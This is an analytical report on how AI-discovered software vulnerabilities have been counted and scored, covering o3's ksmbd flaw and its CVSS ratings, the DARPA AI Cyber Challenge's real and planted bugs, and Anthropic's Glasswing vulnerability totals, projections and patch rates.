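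But o3 did not get that head start. Heelan's instructions named a class of bug but did not describe the benchmark, so they did not direct the model to any particular place where the code frees the record. The logoff flaw also requires a second connection active at the same moment, which the benchmark bug does not. Heelan believed it was the first publicly discussed vulnerability of this concurrent kind that a language model had found. So the resemblance makes the flaw less novel, but it does little to explain how o3 found it. In this experiment, Heelan did not have the easy automatic check that his reply relies on, so he had to check by reading.

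### Scores from 4.7 to 8.8

The kernel developers fixed the flaw and published its CVE on 20 May 2025, which confirms that the bug was real. The CVE is weaker evidence of how serious the bug was, because since February 2024 the kernel project has assigned CVEs to any fix with a potential security impact. Doyensec considers this policy pragmatic though controversial.

Red Hat's *CVE-2025-37899* lists three competing scores. Red Hat gives it 4.7, NVD 7.8, and the CVE record itself 8.8. The two higher scores assume that the attacker needs an ordinary account and can read, alter and shut down everything. They differ only in whether the attacker must already have local access to the computer or can attack over the network:

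```
Impact                   = 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³)                = 5.873

Exploitability, local    = 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85  = 1.835
Exploitability, network  = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85  = 2.835

Base score, local        = roundup(5.873 + 1.835)            = 7.8
Base score, network      = roundup(5.873 + 2.835)            = 8.8
```

CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-37899* (2025) shows the same components for the local version, rounded to 5.9 and 1.8.

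Network access is the better description, since the attack consists of messages to a file server. The 8.8 score is less convincing in its assumption that the attack is easy. The attacker has to win a race, yet the score uses the same inputs as the one for the game server flaw, which lets a player become an administrator with a single message.

The kernel project defended this assumption for another ksmbd race in MITRE's *CVE-2025-37926* (2025), arguing that the attacker can send both competing requests and that the vulnerable moment can last up to two seconds. The attacker can also send both requests in the logoff flaw, but its code clears the pointer immediately after releasing the record. The other thread therefore has to read the pointer in that tiny gap, or have read it just before and still be using it. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerability reports from researchers, rated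 attack complexity as high for a comparable race in ksmbd's login code in its *Linux Kernel ksmbd smb2_sess_setup Preauth_HashValue Race Condition Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025).

The kernel project may also overrate the severity of ksmbd bugs. It gave the same 8.8 to a flaw in which a client renames a file to an empty name, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-37956* (2025), while NVD scored that flaw 5.5. Doyensec, which found the flaw, wrote that it would only cause a kernel error.

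Red Hat's score errs in the other direction. It assumes local access, a difficult attack and no harm beyond a crash. Oracle's *CVE-2025-37899* (2025) gives the same score and rates the impact as low. Changing the disputed assumptions one at a time gives this range:

| Access | Attack complexity | Harm | Score | Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | High | Crash only | 4.7 | Red Hat, Oracle |
| Network | High | Crash only | 5.3 | none |
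| Network | High | Full control | 7.5 | none |
| Local | Low | Full control | 7.8 | NVD |
| Network | Low | Full control | 8.8 | CVE record |

The two unpublished combinations, which score 5.3 and 7.5, fit the facts best. The 5.3 is easy to defend under FIRST's rules because an attacker could clearly cause at least a crash. The 7.5 is justified only if a skilled attacker could use the race condition to take control of the kernel.

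The published scores also changed over time. OpenCVE (2025) recorded 5.5 (medium) the day after publication, 4.7 (medium) in June and 7.8 (high) in November.

### How many servers were exposed

Red Hat's *Bug 2367544 (CVE-2025-37899)* (2025) gives the flaw low priority and low severity. These ratings probably reflect Red Hat's own products as much as the bug. GCVE reproduces a Red Hat notice about the empty-name flaw in the same server, and all 276 product entries in it are marked as unaffected.

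Few Linux machines run ksmbd. Hrvoje Mišetić, writing for the security company Sysdig in 2023, noted that most distributions did not build it into the kernel or enable it by default. Open Source Watch explained, when discussing an earlier ksmbd flaw, that an administrator has to switch it on and configure it. Sensible administrators also do not expose SMB to the internet, so most attackers would already have to be inside the organisation's network and have a valid account.

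The attack described in o3's report also requires a client to bind a second connection to a session, which is probably impossible without multichannel. Doyensec lists multichannel among the ksmbd features that are off by default, so even many servers that run ksmbd were probably safe from this attack.

The affected code reached real products. OpenCVE lists six Ubuntu security notices for the flaw, including some for the kernels that Ubuntu supplies for Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. It also shows that EPSS, a statistical model that forecasts how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw, gave a probability of 0.017% in July 2025.

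### No public exploit

o3's report ended its summary of the flaw with "arbitrary code execution in kernel context", which means full control of the machine. Nobody appears to have demonstrated this publicly. Heelan's post contains no exploit, and it does not even show a crash. The database entry VulDB's *Linux Kernel up to 6.12.27/6.14.5/6.15-rc4 ksmbd smb2_sess_setup use after free* calls exploitation easy, yet it also reports that no exploit is available. Tenable's *CVE-2025-37899* links to a third-party code repository named after the flaw, but a link in such a list is no evidence of a working attack.

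People who build exploits for ksmbd had reasons to choose other bugs. Doyensec began with use-after-frees, because attackers can nearly always exploit them, but put many aside because exploiting them required races and specific timing. The researchers then considered the bug that releases the same user twice. That attack would have had to vary with the length of the username, because longer names are stored in a different pool of memory.

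They settled on an out-of-bounds write that happens every time a client sends the right request. It let an attacker with local access to an Ubuntu machine gain full control. The exploit could take several attempts, but it failed in less than 10% of cases. Even with this more reliable bug, they did not build a remote attack, which would also have required a separate flaw that revealed where the kernel keeps its data in memory. An attacker using the logoff flaw from another computer would probably need such a flaw too, and would also have to win the race.

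## What did the AI Cyber Challenge's unplanted bugs amount to?

Heelan had to judge o3's reports by reading them. The AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025, checked findings more mechanically. Teams built systems that looked for and fixed flaws without human help. A system earned points for finding a flaw only if it produced an input that made the program crash or otherwise misbehave.

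The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs so that they could score the competing systems. The systems also found bugs that were already in the code.

### The SQLite bug from the semifinal

Team Atlanta's system found the first unplanted bug in the semifinal in August 2024, when the competing systems searched five programs, including SQLite and the Linux kernel. *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, by DARPA's programme manager Andrew Carney, lists it as the only real bug found in that round, along with 22 of the 59 planted flaws. The bug earned Team Atlanta no points, but the team did well enough on the planted flaws to be one of the seven teams to which DARPA (2024) awarded $2 million and a place in the final.

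The bug is in FTS5, SQLite's text-search module. Someone setting up a search table can choose a "trigram" tokenizer, which splits text into three-character pieces, and pass it options as pairs of a name and a value, such as `case_sensitive 1`. This command leaves out the value:

```sql
CREATE VIRTUAL TABLE t USING fts5(s, tokenize='trigram case_sensitive');
```

SQLite looked for the value anyway. Simplified, the code was:

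```c
for (i = 0; i < nArg; i += 2) {        /* options come in pairs */
    const char *zArg = azArg[i+1];     /* the value may not exist */
    /* ... if the option is "case_sensitive": */
    if (zArg[0] != '0' && zArg[0] != '1')    /* crashes here */
```

SQLite reads one place past the end of a list, but the result is only a crash, as Team Atlanta's *Autonomously Uncovering and Fixing a Hidden Vulnerability in SQLite3* explains. SQLite had reserved more memory than the list needed and filled it with zeros, so it reads a zero, treats it as an address and crashes. An attacker can't influence what it reads. As with the 2025 SQLite flaw, the attacker would also need a way to run SQL or, ZeroPath adds, to supply a malicious database file.

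The organisers reported the bug to SQLite's developers on 6 August in a forum post, *Crash in FTS5 Module* (AIxCC Reporting, 2024), and the developers committed a fix the same day. They described the fix in their release notes as "improved robustness". Team Atlanta conceded that human researchers "might consider this bug trivial". Two related tokenizers in SQLite already rejected an odd number of arguments, so anyone comparing the three functions could have noticed the missing check.

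It was not clearly the first find of its kind, either. When news of the semifinal reached a security mailing list, Alfredo Ortega (2024) replied that he had found a heap overflow in the OpenBSD kernel with the Mistral-Medium model almost six months earlier. His find would also predate the Big Sleep discovery that Google presented as a first, though Google's claim was about AI agents and Ortega described using a simple tool.

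### Three counts of the final's real flaws

In the final, seven systems ran for about 143 hours without human intervention. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied the contest's records and the finalists' code in *SoK*, and found that all seven systems combined ordinary fuzzing with language models, in very different proportions. The organisers supplied the harnesses in the format of Google's OSS-Fuzz service. In some challenges the systems had to search a whole program, and in others only a recent change to it.

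Sources give three different totals for the real flaws. DARPA announced 18 on 8 August 2025, just after the final, in *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense*. Zhang and colleagues count 25 distinct flaws. Helen Woeste's *Hack to the Future* gives 27, the number of candidates that the security company Ada Logics later reproduced.

| Source | Total | In C | In Java | What it counts |
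|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA | 18 | 6 | 12 | Flaws announced just after the final |
| Zhang and colleagues | 25 | 10 | 15 | Distinct flaws in the contest's records |
| Woeste | 27 | not given | not given | Candidates that Ada Logics reproduced |

Nobody has published a list that reconciles the different counts of real flaws. DARPA's count of 18 was an early figure, given while the agency was still correcting its numbers. DARPA first put the total of planted flaws at 70, then changed it to 63. One of the 18 real flaws was a bug in systemd, a core component of most Linux distributions, that the maintainers had found and patched in parallel, so at most 17 were still unknown to maintainers. Team Atlanta counts six real flaws of its own, but that includes the SQLite bug from the semifinal, which DARPA lists separately.

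The totals also depend on when two crashes count as the same flaw. Five of the planted flaws were one mistake repeated on different lines of a single function, and several systems merged them. Zhang and colleagues' list of real flaws includes three integer overflows in shadowsocks-libev, a networking tool, and nine failures in PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files. A rule that merged more crashes could easily lower the total from 25 towards 18.

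The organisers used a few real, previously unknown flaws as planted ones. They had found these while preparing the challenges or taken them from unreported OSS-Fuzz results.

### Mostly crashes

Zhang and colleagues withheld the details of the real flaws but list how each one showed up. The ten in C were:

| Failure | Number | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Signed integer overflow | 4 | shadowsocks-libev (3), little-cms |
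| Abort signal | 2 | curl, systemd |
| Heap buffer overflow | 1 | curl |
| Stack buffer overflow | 1 | Wireshark |
| Segmentation fault | 1 | curl |
| Memory leak | 1 | mongoose |

A signed integer overflow means a calculation produced a number too large for its type. It is often harmless, but it can be dangerous if the program uses the result as a size or an array index. An abort means the program stopped itself, usually because a check failed. The two buffer overflows look the most serious, but the label alone doesn't show that an attacker could take control, because AddressSanitizer applies it to reads past the end of a buffer as well as writes.

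Most of the 15 Java flaws were stack overflows or out-of-memory errors. A Java stack overflow is much milder than the Wireshark bug, despite the similar name. It happens when function calls nest too deeply, and Java stops the work with an error before any memory is corrupted. The likely harm is that someone could crash a service by sending it a malicious file.

The severity of such a crash then depends almost entirely on who can send the file. An analyst who assumes that a server accepts documents from anyone on the internet would score it at 7.5 (high), but a project that expects its users to handle these errors would not call it a vulnerability.

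### What survived triage

Ada Logics reproduced all 27 candidates before anyone contacted the maintainers, so they were real bugs. According to Woeste, however, some fell outside their project's threat model. The Apache POI project, which maintains a Java library for Microsoft Office files, tells users to expect any type of exception when the library processes a document, so a bug that only causes an exception doesn't count. Other bugs had disappeared because the projects had changed their code since the contest. OSS-Fuzz had already found one of the bugs, which the project had not yet fixed.

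Woeste does not say how many bugs fell into each group or how many remained. She names six affected projects: curl, shadowsocks-libev, little-cms, mongoose, healthcare-data-harmonization and hertzbeat. These account for 10 of the 25 flaws in Zhang and colleagues' list, and the other 15 were in PDFBox, POI, systemd and Wireshark. If the six are the only projects that ended up with something to fix, then those 15, including the stack buffer overflow in Wireshark, did not need fixing. Woeste does not explain how she chose the names, so this is an inference.

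Of the ten flaws in the six projects, four are integer overflows, one is a memory leak, two make Java programs run out of stack or memory, and the remaining three are in curl. As a group, they are not alarming. DARPA, Zhang and colleagues, and Woeste give no CVE identifier or severity rating for any of the real flaws from the final, so the public record does not show that any of them was serious.

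The contest teams had given the projects their fuzzing harnesses before triage was complete. Woeste thinks the projects probably used them to find the same bugs again, which would explain the early fixes. If so, ordinary fuzzing was enough to expose those bugs once a suitable harness existed. Some of the programs had been fuzzed little beforehand. The organisers had to add several to OSS-Fuzz for the contest, and four of the six that Woeste names had only one harness each in the final.

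Curl is different because it had 17 harnesses and a long history of testing. Some time after the final, its lead developer, Stenberg, wrote in *AIxCC curl details* that he was still waiting for details of some teams' scans. The heap buffer overflow in curl, potentially the most serious flaw left on the list, therefore remains unexplained.

### Fuzzing the planted flaws

Stenberg examined the flaws the organisers had planted in curl. He considered them "rather straight forward" and suspected that many current tools could find them. One copied the `X-Powered-By` HTTP header into a 64-byte buffer without checking the header's length. Three others were nearly identical null-pointer crashes in handlers for invented network protocols, one of which was called "totallyfineprotocl".

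Zhang and colleagues tested how many of the 63 planted flaws a fuzzer could find with no language model involved. They gave it 16 processor cores for each harness and ran it for up to six hours, three times over, counting a flaw as found if any of the three runs hit it. The whole test took 8,906 CPU-hours, compared with the 150 that Google spent fuzzing SQLite. Together with DARPA's figure of 54 planted flaws found by the seven systems, the results work out as follows:

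| | C | Java | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 40 | 23 | 63 |
| Found by the fuzzer | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| Found by contest systems but not the fuzzer | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Found by neither | 2 | 5 | 7 |

The setup helped the fuzzer, because Zhang and colleagues ran it only on harnesses that led to a planted flaw, while the contest systems had to divide their time among as many as 55 harnesses in one program. But the comparison also favored the contest systems, because the 22 flaws are the combined total from seven of them, and no single system found them all. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gain to language models. Nearly all the systems already ran several fuzzers in parallel. One of them, FuzzingBrain, added only language models to that and found several flaws that the fuzzer had missed.

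Some of the 22 bugs required input in a complicated format. To reach one flaw in PDFBox, for example, a system had to build a valid PDF file containing a particular kind of form. As with SQL, random changes usually break the input, but a model can read the code that parses the format and write a script to produce a suitable file.

Others could be triggered only by encoded input. Java programs that unpack archives must check for file names containing `../`, which could put a file outside the intended folder. In one planted flaw, the program cleaned up the name before decoding it, so `%2e%2e%2f` would survive the cleaning and then turn into `../`. Nothing guides a fuzzer toward those nine characters until it finds a name that works, much as nothing guided AFL toward SQLite's row identifier. Other flaws required compressed data, text that matched a pattern, or numbers that satisfied an equation.

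It is also harder to tell when an input has triggered a flaw in Java, because many Java flaws do not cause a crash. A Java fuzzer looks for other signs instead. Team Atlanta notes that the fuzzer reports that an attacker could make a program load a class of their choice only if the input makes the program load a class named exactly `jaz.Zer`.

The biggest help was a hint about where to look. For 15 of the 22 flaws, the organisers had hidden the flaw in a recent code change of 163 to 1,407 lines. A model could read the change and work out an input to trigger the flaw, but the fuzzer did not use that information.

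The `X-Powered-By` overflow appears to be one of these 15. Anyone reading the function would see the missing length check, but the fuzzer never triggered the overflow. Neither the fuzzer nor any of the seven systems could trigger two of the three null-pointer crashes that Stenberg thought crude, because the input first had to pass through encryption or similar calculations, which the models kept getting wrong. The contest gave points only for producing an input that proved a flaw, which is a separate skill from spotting the flaw in the code.

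### From planted flaws to real ones

These percentages do not carry over to real flaws. The organisers decided how hard the planted ones would be, and they made most of those in Wireshark and a few other C programs easy to find by fuzzing because they wanted to test patching there. That inflates the fuzzer's 75% success rate in C. At least two of the flaws that Zhang and colleagues cite as wins over fuzzing were backdoors of the kind planted in hacking competitions, marked with the word "flag" in the code, which gives a model reading the source an obvious clue.

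The hints have a counterpart in practice, since Google already runs Big Sleep on every change to Chrome, but they would not help anyone find a bug that has been in a program for ten years.

Fuzzers would probably also do worse on real flaws than on planted ones. In a program that OSS-Fuzz has tested for years, the bugs within easy reach of its harnesses are mostly gone, so those that remain tend to be the ones fuzzers struggle with. Planted flaws have not been through those years of testing. This difference matters much more for curl than for a healthcare program with one harness. Zhang and colleagues report no fuzzing baseline for the 25 real flaws, which would have shown whether fuzzers did worse on them.

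The contest results may also understate what the systems could do. Two of the top three stopped working partway through the final, and another system produced more than 1,200 inputs for a single planted flaw before it ran out of resources and crashed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that reliably applied just the basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

### What the finalists found afterwards

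After the final, DARPA set aside another $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on important software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 the finalists had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux, SQLite and Redis, and had earned $830,000. The article does not give the vulnerabilities' severity, which is also hard to infer from the prize money. Payments averaged exactly $10,000 per vulnerability, but DARPA capped them at $10,000 per project, and the article does not reconcile the two figures.

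Some finalists have also published their own totals:

| Finalist | Finds | Response from maintainers | Published severities |
|---|---|---|---|
| FuzzingBrain | 62 in 26 projects | 43 confirmed, 36 fixed | 4 critical, 18 high, 32 medium, 3 low |
| Team Atlanta | 25 in 16 projects | 9 fixed, 8 more confirmed | none for the full group |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 12 in and around the Linux kernel, 10 elsewhere | not given | none |

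The figures for Team Atlanta and 42-b3yond-6ug come from Woeste. Team Atlanta's count of 25 is unrelated to the 25 real flaws from the final. The three teams' totals should not be added to DARPA's 83, because some bugs probably appear in both.

FuzzingBrain gives the most detail. The team assigned the severity ratings itself, rated only 57 of the 62 finds, and does not identify the four it rated critical. "Confirmed" here means that maintainers acknowledged a real bug, not necessarily that they agreed it was a vulnerability or accepted the team's rating.

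Some of the finds mattered. One was a heap buffer overflow in simdutf, a text-conversion library that Node.js and many other programs depend on. The team rated its severity high, and the maintainers fixed it in a new release. Five others were in BlueZ, Linux's Bluetooth software, and were still unfixed in February 2026. Another, which the team rated medium, was a flaw in curl that could let a connection skip authentication. It is a logic error that an ordinary fuzzer would probably never detect.

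Other entries are weaker. The team rated a memory error in OpenLDAP's import code high, but an attacker could exploit it only where an organisation imports directory files from people it does not trust. A crash in Net-SNMP, rated medium, is in a function that apparently reads the program's own configuration, which normally only an administrator can change. Two of the six bugs in the printing system CUPS seem, from their names, to be in its fuzzing code rather than the software people run. The list also includes the same kind of memory exhaustion bug in the function `rust_demangle` twice, once in Ghidra and once in Binutils. If the two programs share that code, the CVE Program would count the two entries as one vulnerability.

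The FuzzingBrain team reports that it found these bugs by having a language model study each project and write new harnesses, then running libFuzzer and AddressSanitizer for 20 hours or more. The model mainly helped by getting the fuzzer into code that nobody had bothered to test. The team estimates that writing harnesses for 26 projects by hand would have taken weeks. That is a lot of time saved, but it also implies that human engineers with the same tools could have found most of these bugs.

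Team Atlanta's later work is harder to assess. In *OSS-CRS*, Chin, Kim and colleagues adapted the winning system to run on a single machine and tried it on eight projects, some of which OSS-Fuzz had tested heavily for years. With a limit of 24 hours and $50 of model use per project, it found ten previously unknown bugs. The team called three of them high severity but did not say who had rated them. By March 2026, maintainers had fixed three of the ten, confirmed another, and not yet responded about the other six. The new software also included plain libFuzzer as a baseline, but Chin and colleagues do not report how many of the ten bugs libFuzzer could find on the same machine in 24 hours.

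## How were the claims of hundreds and thousands of zero-days counted?

The contest finalists reported tens of later finds. In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported hundreds and then thousands. Outsiders cannot check that many flaws one by one, so the value of these totals depends on what Anthropic counted as a flaw, who reviewed it, and how much of each total is a projection.

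### Five hundred flaws and three examples

On 5 February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and announced that the model had found more than 500 previously unknown high-severity flaws in open-source libraries. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the model found them without special tools or prompts. According to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026), an Anthropic employee or an outside security researcher had validated each flaw. Some could only crash a system, while others could corrupt memory.

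The announcement highlighted flaws in Ghostscript, which processes PDF and PostScript files; OpenSC, which handles smart cards; and CGIF, a small library for making GIF images. Two weeks later Joe (2026), a contributor to a security mailing list, found what appeared to be the public fix for each. So all three were probably real bugs that the maintainers thought worth fixing. However, none had a CVE, and no released version of Ghostscript included the fix yet.

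Three examples are less than 1% of the total. Outsiders could not check whether the other bugs were real, whether the maintainers already knew about them, or whether they deserved a "high" severity rating, which can depend on who can supply the input that triggers the bug.

Later that month Anthropic repeated the figure of 500, described the bugs as undetected for decades, and said it was still "working through triage". It had evidently not finished judging the bugs' novelty and severity, though its staff and outside researchers may well have confirmed by then that all 500 were real.

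### "Thousands" on the strength of 198 reviews

On 7 April Anthropic announced a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. It gave only selected organisations access, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the company had identified "thousands of additional high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities" in open-source and commercial software.

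They describe the search as follows:

1. Claude ranks each file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain interesting bugs.
2. Separate copies of the model each take one file, starting with the most promising. The prompt amounts to a request to find a vulnerability.
3. Each copy reads the code, runs the program to test its suspicions, and writes a report with a proof of concept if it finds something.
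4. Another copy of the model reads the report and judges whether the bug is "real and interesting". This step removes bugs that are technically valid but affect almost nobody.
5. Human contractors check the most severe of the remaining reports before Anthropic sends them to the maintainers.

By the time of the announcement, the contractors had reviewed 198 reports. They gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them and came within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that if these rates held for the remaining findings, Anthropic would have more than a thousand further critical vulnerabilities and thousands more high-severity ones. They acknowledged that the ratings were uncertain.

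The count of "thousands" was based mostly on the model's own ratings, and people had checked only a small part of them. The contractors saw the reports that the model rated most severe, after it had discarded those it classed as uninteresting. High agreement on those reports is therefore weak evidence about the rest.

Outsiders could not check the count against public records. Anthropic said it was withholding details because fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities had been fully patched. In mid-April the security company VulnCheck searched for CVEs credited to Anthropic's researchers and found 40, only one of which explicitly named Glasswing.

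### Fifteen sealed documents

Anthropic published 15 hashes so that others could check some of its claims later. A hash is a short string computed from a document. Nobody can practically recover the document from the hash or write a different document with the same hash. If Anthropic later publishes a report that matches one of the hashes, readers will know that it had that report in April.

Carlini and colleagues promised to replace each hash with the document it represents within 135 days of reporting the flaw. The 15 documents cover browser attacks, a flaw in the software that runs virtual machines, ways to gain administrator rights, a phone lock-screen bypass, a remote crash, weaknesses in cryptography libraries, and a logic flaw in Linux. In mid-July, about a hundred days after the announcement, none of the 15 hashes had been replaced.

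Some of the underlying flaws have probably become public since. In November, Anthropic's list of published flaws included an out-of-bounds write in Firecracker, a virtual-machine monitor written in the memory-safe language Rust. This flaw fits the April description of a memory-corruption flaw in a "memory-safe" monitor. The list also included a complete bypass of certificate checks in the cryptography library Botan, much like one of the cryptography flaws described in April.

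But matching a hash requires the exact document, so a resemblance is not enough. Anthropic's newer public ledger cannot be matched directly to the April hashes, because it uses a longer version of the hash function on documents in a different format.

The hashes would be modest evidence even if Anthropic published every document behind them. Carlini and colleagues point out that a hash proves nothing about a document's contents, and the document could be empty. Fifteen good reports would support the claims about those particular flaws and exploits, but not the claim about thousands of others.

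### From 23,019 candidates to 1,094 confirmed

The next set of figures was much more informative. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update dated 22 May, covers the company's own scans of more than 1,000 open-source projects:

| Stage | Number | Share of reviewed findings |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates of any severity | 23,019 | |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 | |
| Reviewed by people | 1,752 | 100% |
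| Judged valid | 1,587 | 90.6% |
| Valid and still rated high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% |

Six outside security firms did most of the reviewing, and Anthropic did a small part. The reviewers rejected 165 findings and lowered the severity ratings of another 493 to medium or low.

The 23,019 in the first row is a count of candidates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a glossary for its public statistics, defines a candidate as any distinct crash or "vulnerability hypothesis" that Claude produced, before any triage. Describing all 23,019 as vulnerabilities therefore assumes that every candidate was real.

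Under the same glossary, a "valid" report (a true positive) can also be a duplicate or a "won't fix" finding, such as a real bug outside the project's threat model or in code that an attacker cannot normally reach. The 90.6% is therefore closer to the share of reports that described a real bug than to the share that described a new vulnerability.

Even so, 1,094 flaws that outside professionals rated high or critical is a large number, and it is far better supported than the February or April claims.

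Anthropic separately reported that the roughly 50 partners using Mythos Preview on their own software had together found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in a month. One partner, Cloudflare, reported 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. The partners are well placed to judge flaws in their own code, but the update does not break their total down into candidates, reviewed findings and confirmed ones.

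### How 1,094 became "nearly 3,900"

Anthropic also estimated that its open-source scans were "on track" to have found nearly 3,900 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, even if the model found nothing more. It applied the reviewers' confirmation rate to everything the model had rated high or critical:

```
Confirmed by reviewers                                    1,094
Expected among the unreviewed   (6,202 − 1,752) × 62.4% ≈ 2,779
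Total                                                   ≈ 3,873
```

More than 70% of the estimate therefore consists of findings that nobody had reviewed. The estimate is sound only if reviewers would confirm those findings at about the same rate as the reviewed ones. That would be a fair assumption if Anthropic had picked the 1,752 reviewed findings at random, but it does not say that it did, and its stated practice is to prioritise the most severe findings. If the reviewers had started with the most convincing reports, they would confirm a smaller share of the rest. If they confirmed the rest at half the rate, the total would be about 2,480.

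The estimate could also be too low because it leaves out the 16,817 candidates that the model rated medium or low, some of which a reviewer might have rated higher. Either way, "thousands" was a reasonable projection by May, though the reviewers had confirmed just over one thousand.

The projection also uses the broad definition of a valid finding. Anthropic's reviewers confirm that a bug is real before they check whether a fix already exists, so some of the 3,900 would turn out to be flaws that someone else had already found.

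### Why did reviewers agree with the model less in May?

In April, reviewers assigned exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 reports. In May, 1,094 of the 1,587 valid findings (about 69%) kept a high or critical rating.

These percentages are defined differently, but that makes the gap between them harder to explain. The May figure is more lenient, because a flaw that drops from critical to high still counts as having kept its rating. At most 69% of those valid findings were exact matches, and probably fewer. Counting the rejected findings as disagreements would lower that maximum to 62%.

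Chance is also a poor explanation for the gap, which is at least 20 percentage points. If the 198 reports were drawn at random, the April figure would typically be within four or five points of the true rate.

The most plausible explanation is that the two groups of reports differed. The first 198 were among the most severe findings from an early search, and Carlini and colleagues say that the bugs they describe were mainly memory-safety bugs, which are easy to verify. By May, reviewers had assessed nearly nine times as many reports, from a scan of more than a thousand projects, so they had probably reached less clear-cut cases. The April group may also have included findings that the model rated medium or low, for which agreement could have been higher.

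The reviewers may have changed too. Anthropic referred to "expert contractors" in April and to six research firms in May, and different firms can apply different standards. The model's rating may also have influenced any reviewers who saw it before choosing their own.

Anthropic's May update does not mention the 89% or explain the drop. Carlini and colleagues' projection assumed that the April result would hold for the larger group. The two sets of figures show that it did not, but they do not show why.

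Ratings from maintainers were lower still. In September, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck compared the findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers had rated 51.3% that way. Garrity suspects that the model was making generic judgements without expert guidance on severity. He also notes that Anthropic did not publish the CVSS inputs behind its ratings, which would have shown where Claude and the maintainers differed.

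This comparison probably overstates the model's performance. Maintainers usually publish a rating in a security advisory, so a report they reject as not being a vulnerability would normally have no maintainer rating and would be left out. On the other hand, maintainers use different scales, and some may rate flaws in their own software too low.

### Reported, acknowledged and patched

A maintainer's fix is better evidence than a reviewer's verdict, because it shows that someone responsible for the code thought the bug worth changing. Alan Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, passed on the first public totals for flaws of all severities in May. Anthropic (2026) updated them on 2 November, by which time the figures covered all Claude models:

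| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

In May, 530 of the reported flaws were rated high or critical, and maintainers had patched 75 of those.

By 22 May, about 71% of the reports had gone straight to maintainers without human review. In April, Carlini and colleagues had said that professionals would check every report before it went out, though they warned that this might change. Anthropic said it reported directly at the maintainers' request, and that the model rated only 175 of the 1,129 bugs reported this way as high or critical. The November dashboard lists maintainers' requests as only one of the reasons for direct reporting.

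Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the reports by November, but Anthropic counts any response as an acknowledgement, so the number does not show how many they accepted.

#### Schneier's objection and the 90-day rule

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (June 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier welcomed the finds but objected that maintainers had patched almost none of them. He thought there was "something fishy" about the data. He considered it "a big problem" that Anthropic refused to release details and the public had to trust the company.

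Anthropic had already given its main defence in the May update. By convention, finders keep a flaw secret for about 90 days to give maintainers time to fix it, or until about 45 days after a patch comes out. Publishing details of unpatched flaws would help attackers. Most of the reports were still within that period, and some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. Anthropic also thought its count left out some patches, since projects do not always announce them.

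This is a good reason to withhold the details of individual flaws, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic could not say how it had chosen the 1,752 findings for review, or how often the reviewers had lowered a critical rating to high or medium. The rule also sets no deadline for most of the findings. Under the terms that Carlini and colleagues described, the deadline is counted from the day Anthropic reports a flaw, and in November it had not yet reported almost 33,000 of its candidates.

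Waiting for the usual 90-day period to end does not fully explain the low number of patches in May. By the November count, more than five months had passed since 22 May, so the period had ended for every report made by that date. Even if all 629 patches known in November fixed flaws from that first group, they would cover only 39% of its 1,596 reports. The true share may be somewhat higher, because Anthropic later found that some reports were duplicates and probably still misses some patches.

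An unpatched report may still be correct. Many projects depend on a few volunteers, and a maintainer may reasonably leave a minor bug for later. Anthropic said that high and critical bugs took two weeks to patch on average, but such an average can include only patched bugs, so early on it will understate how long patching takes.

#### Where the bottleneck was

Anthropic blamed the backlog on a shortage of people to check findings. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (Anthropic, 8 October 2026) reports more than 29,000 candidates, of which Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000. Anthropic therefore offered maintainers a scanner that would send them findings, which they would check themselves.

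Reporting was also an obstacle. By November outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009 as valid, but only 1,862 reviewed findings had gone to maintainers. Some of the other 4,147 valid findings will have been duplicates or already fixed, and some may have gone out as direct reports. Anthropic says it had not yet had the capacity to report many of the others.

### Was the programme stalling?

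In November, Garrity drew a harsher conclusion from the same data. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixed flaws, 15 more than in September, against almost 12,000 new candidates. The figures come from Anthropic's ledger, which lists a hash for each finding the company has reported or plans to report. Poireault's news story, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), focused on the 217 fixes.

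The ledger is a poor measure of the number of fixes. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched findings in September and 629 in November, an increase of 208, compared with 15 in the ledger. The ledger withholds a finding's details until its disclosure period ends, which may explain part of the difference, but Anthropic does not reconcile the two numbers. VulnCheck's own search also found 442 CVEs attributable to Anthropic, twice the number of fixes in the ledger. By any of these counts, fixes continued but lagged far behind discoveries.

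Poireault also describes 5,276 of the ledger's entries as validated, unique vulnerabilities. That count excludes only duplicates and withdrawn entries, and it includes thousands of reports that no outside firm had checked.

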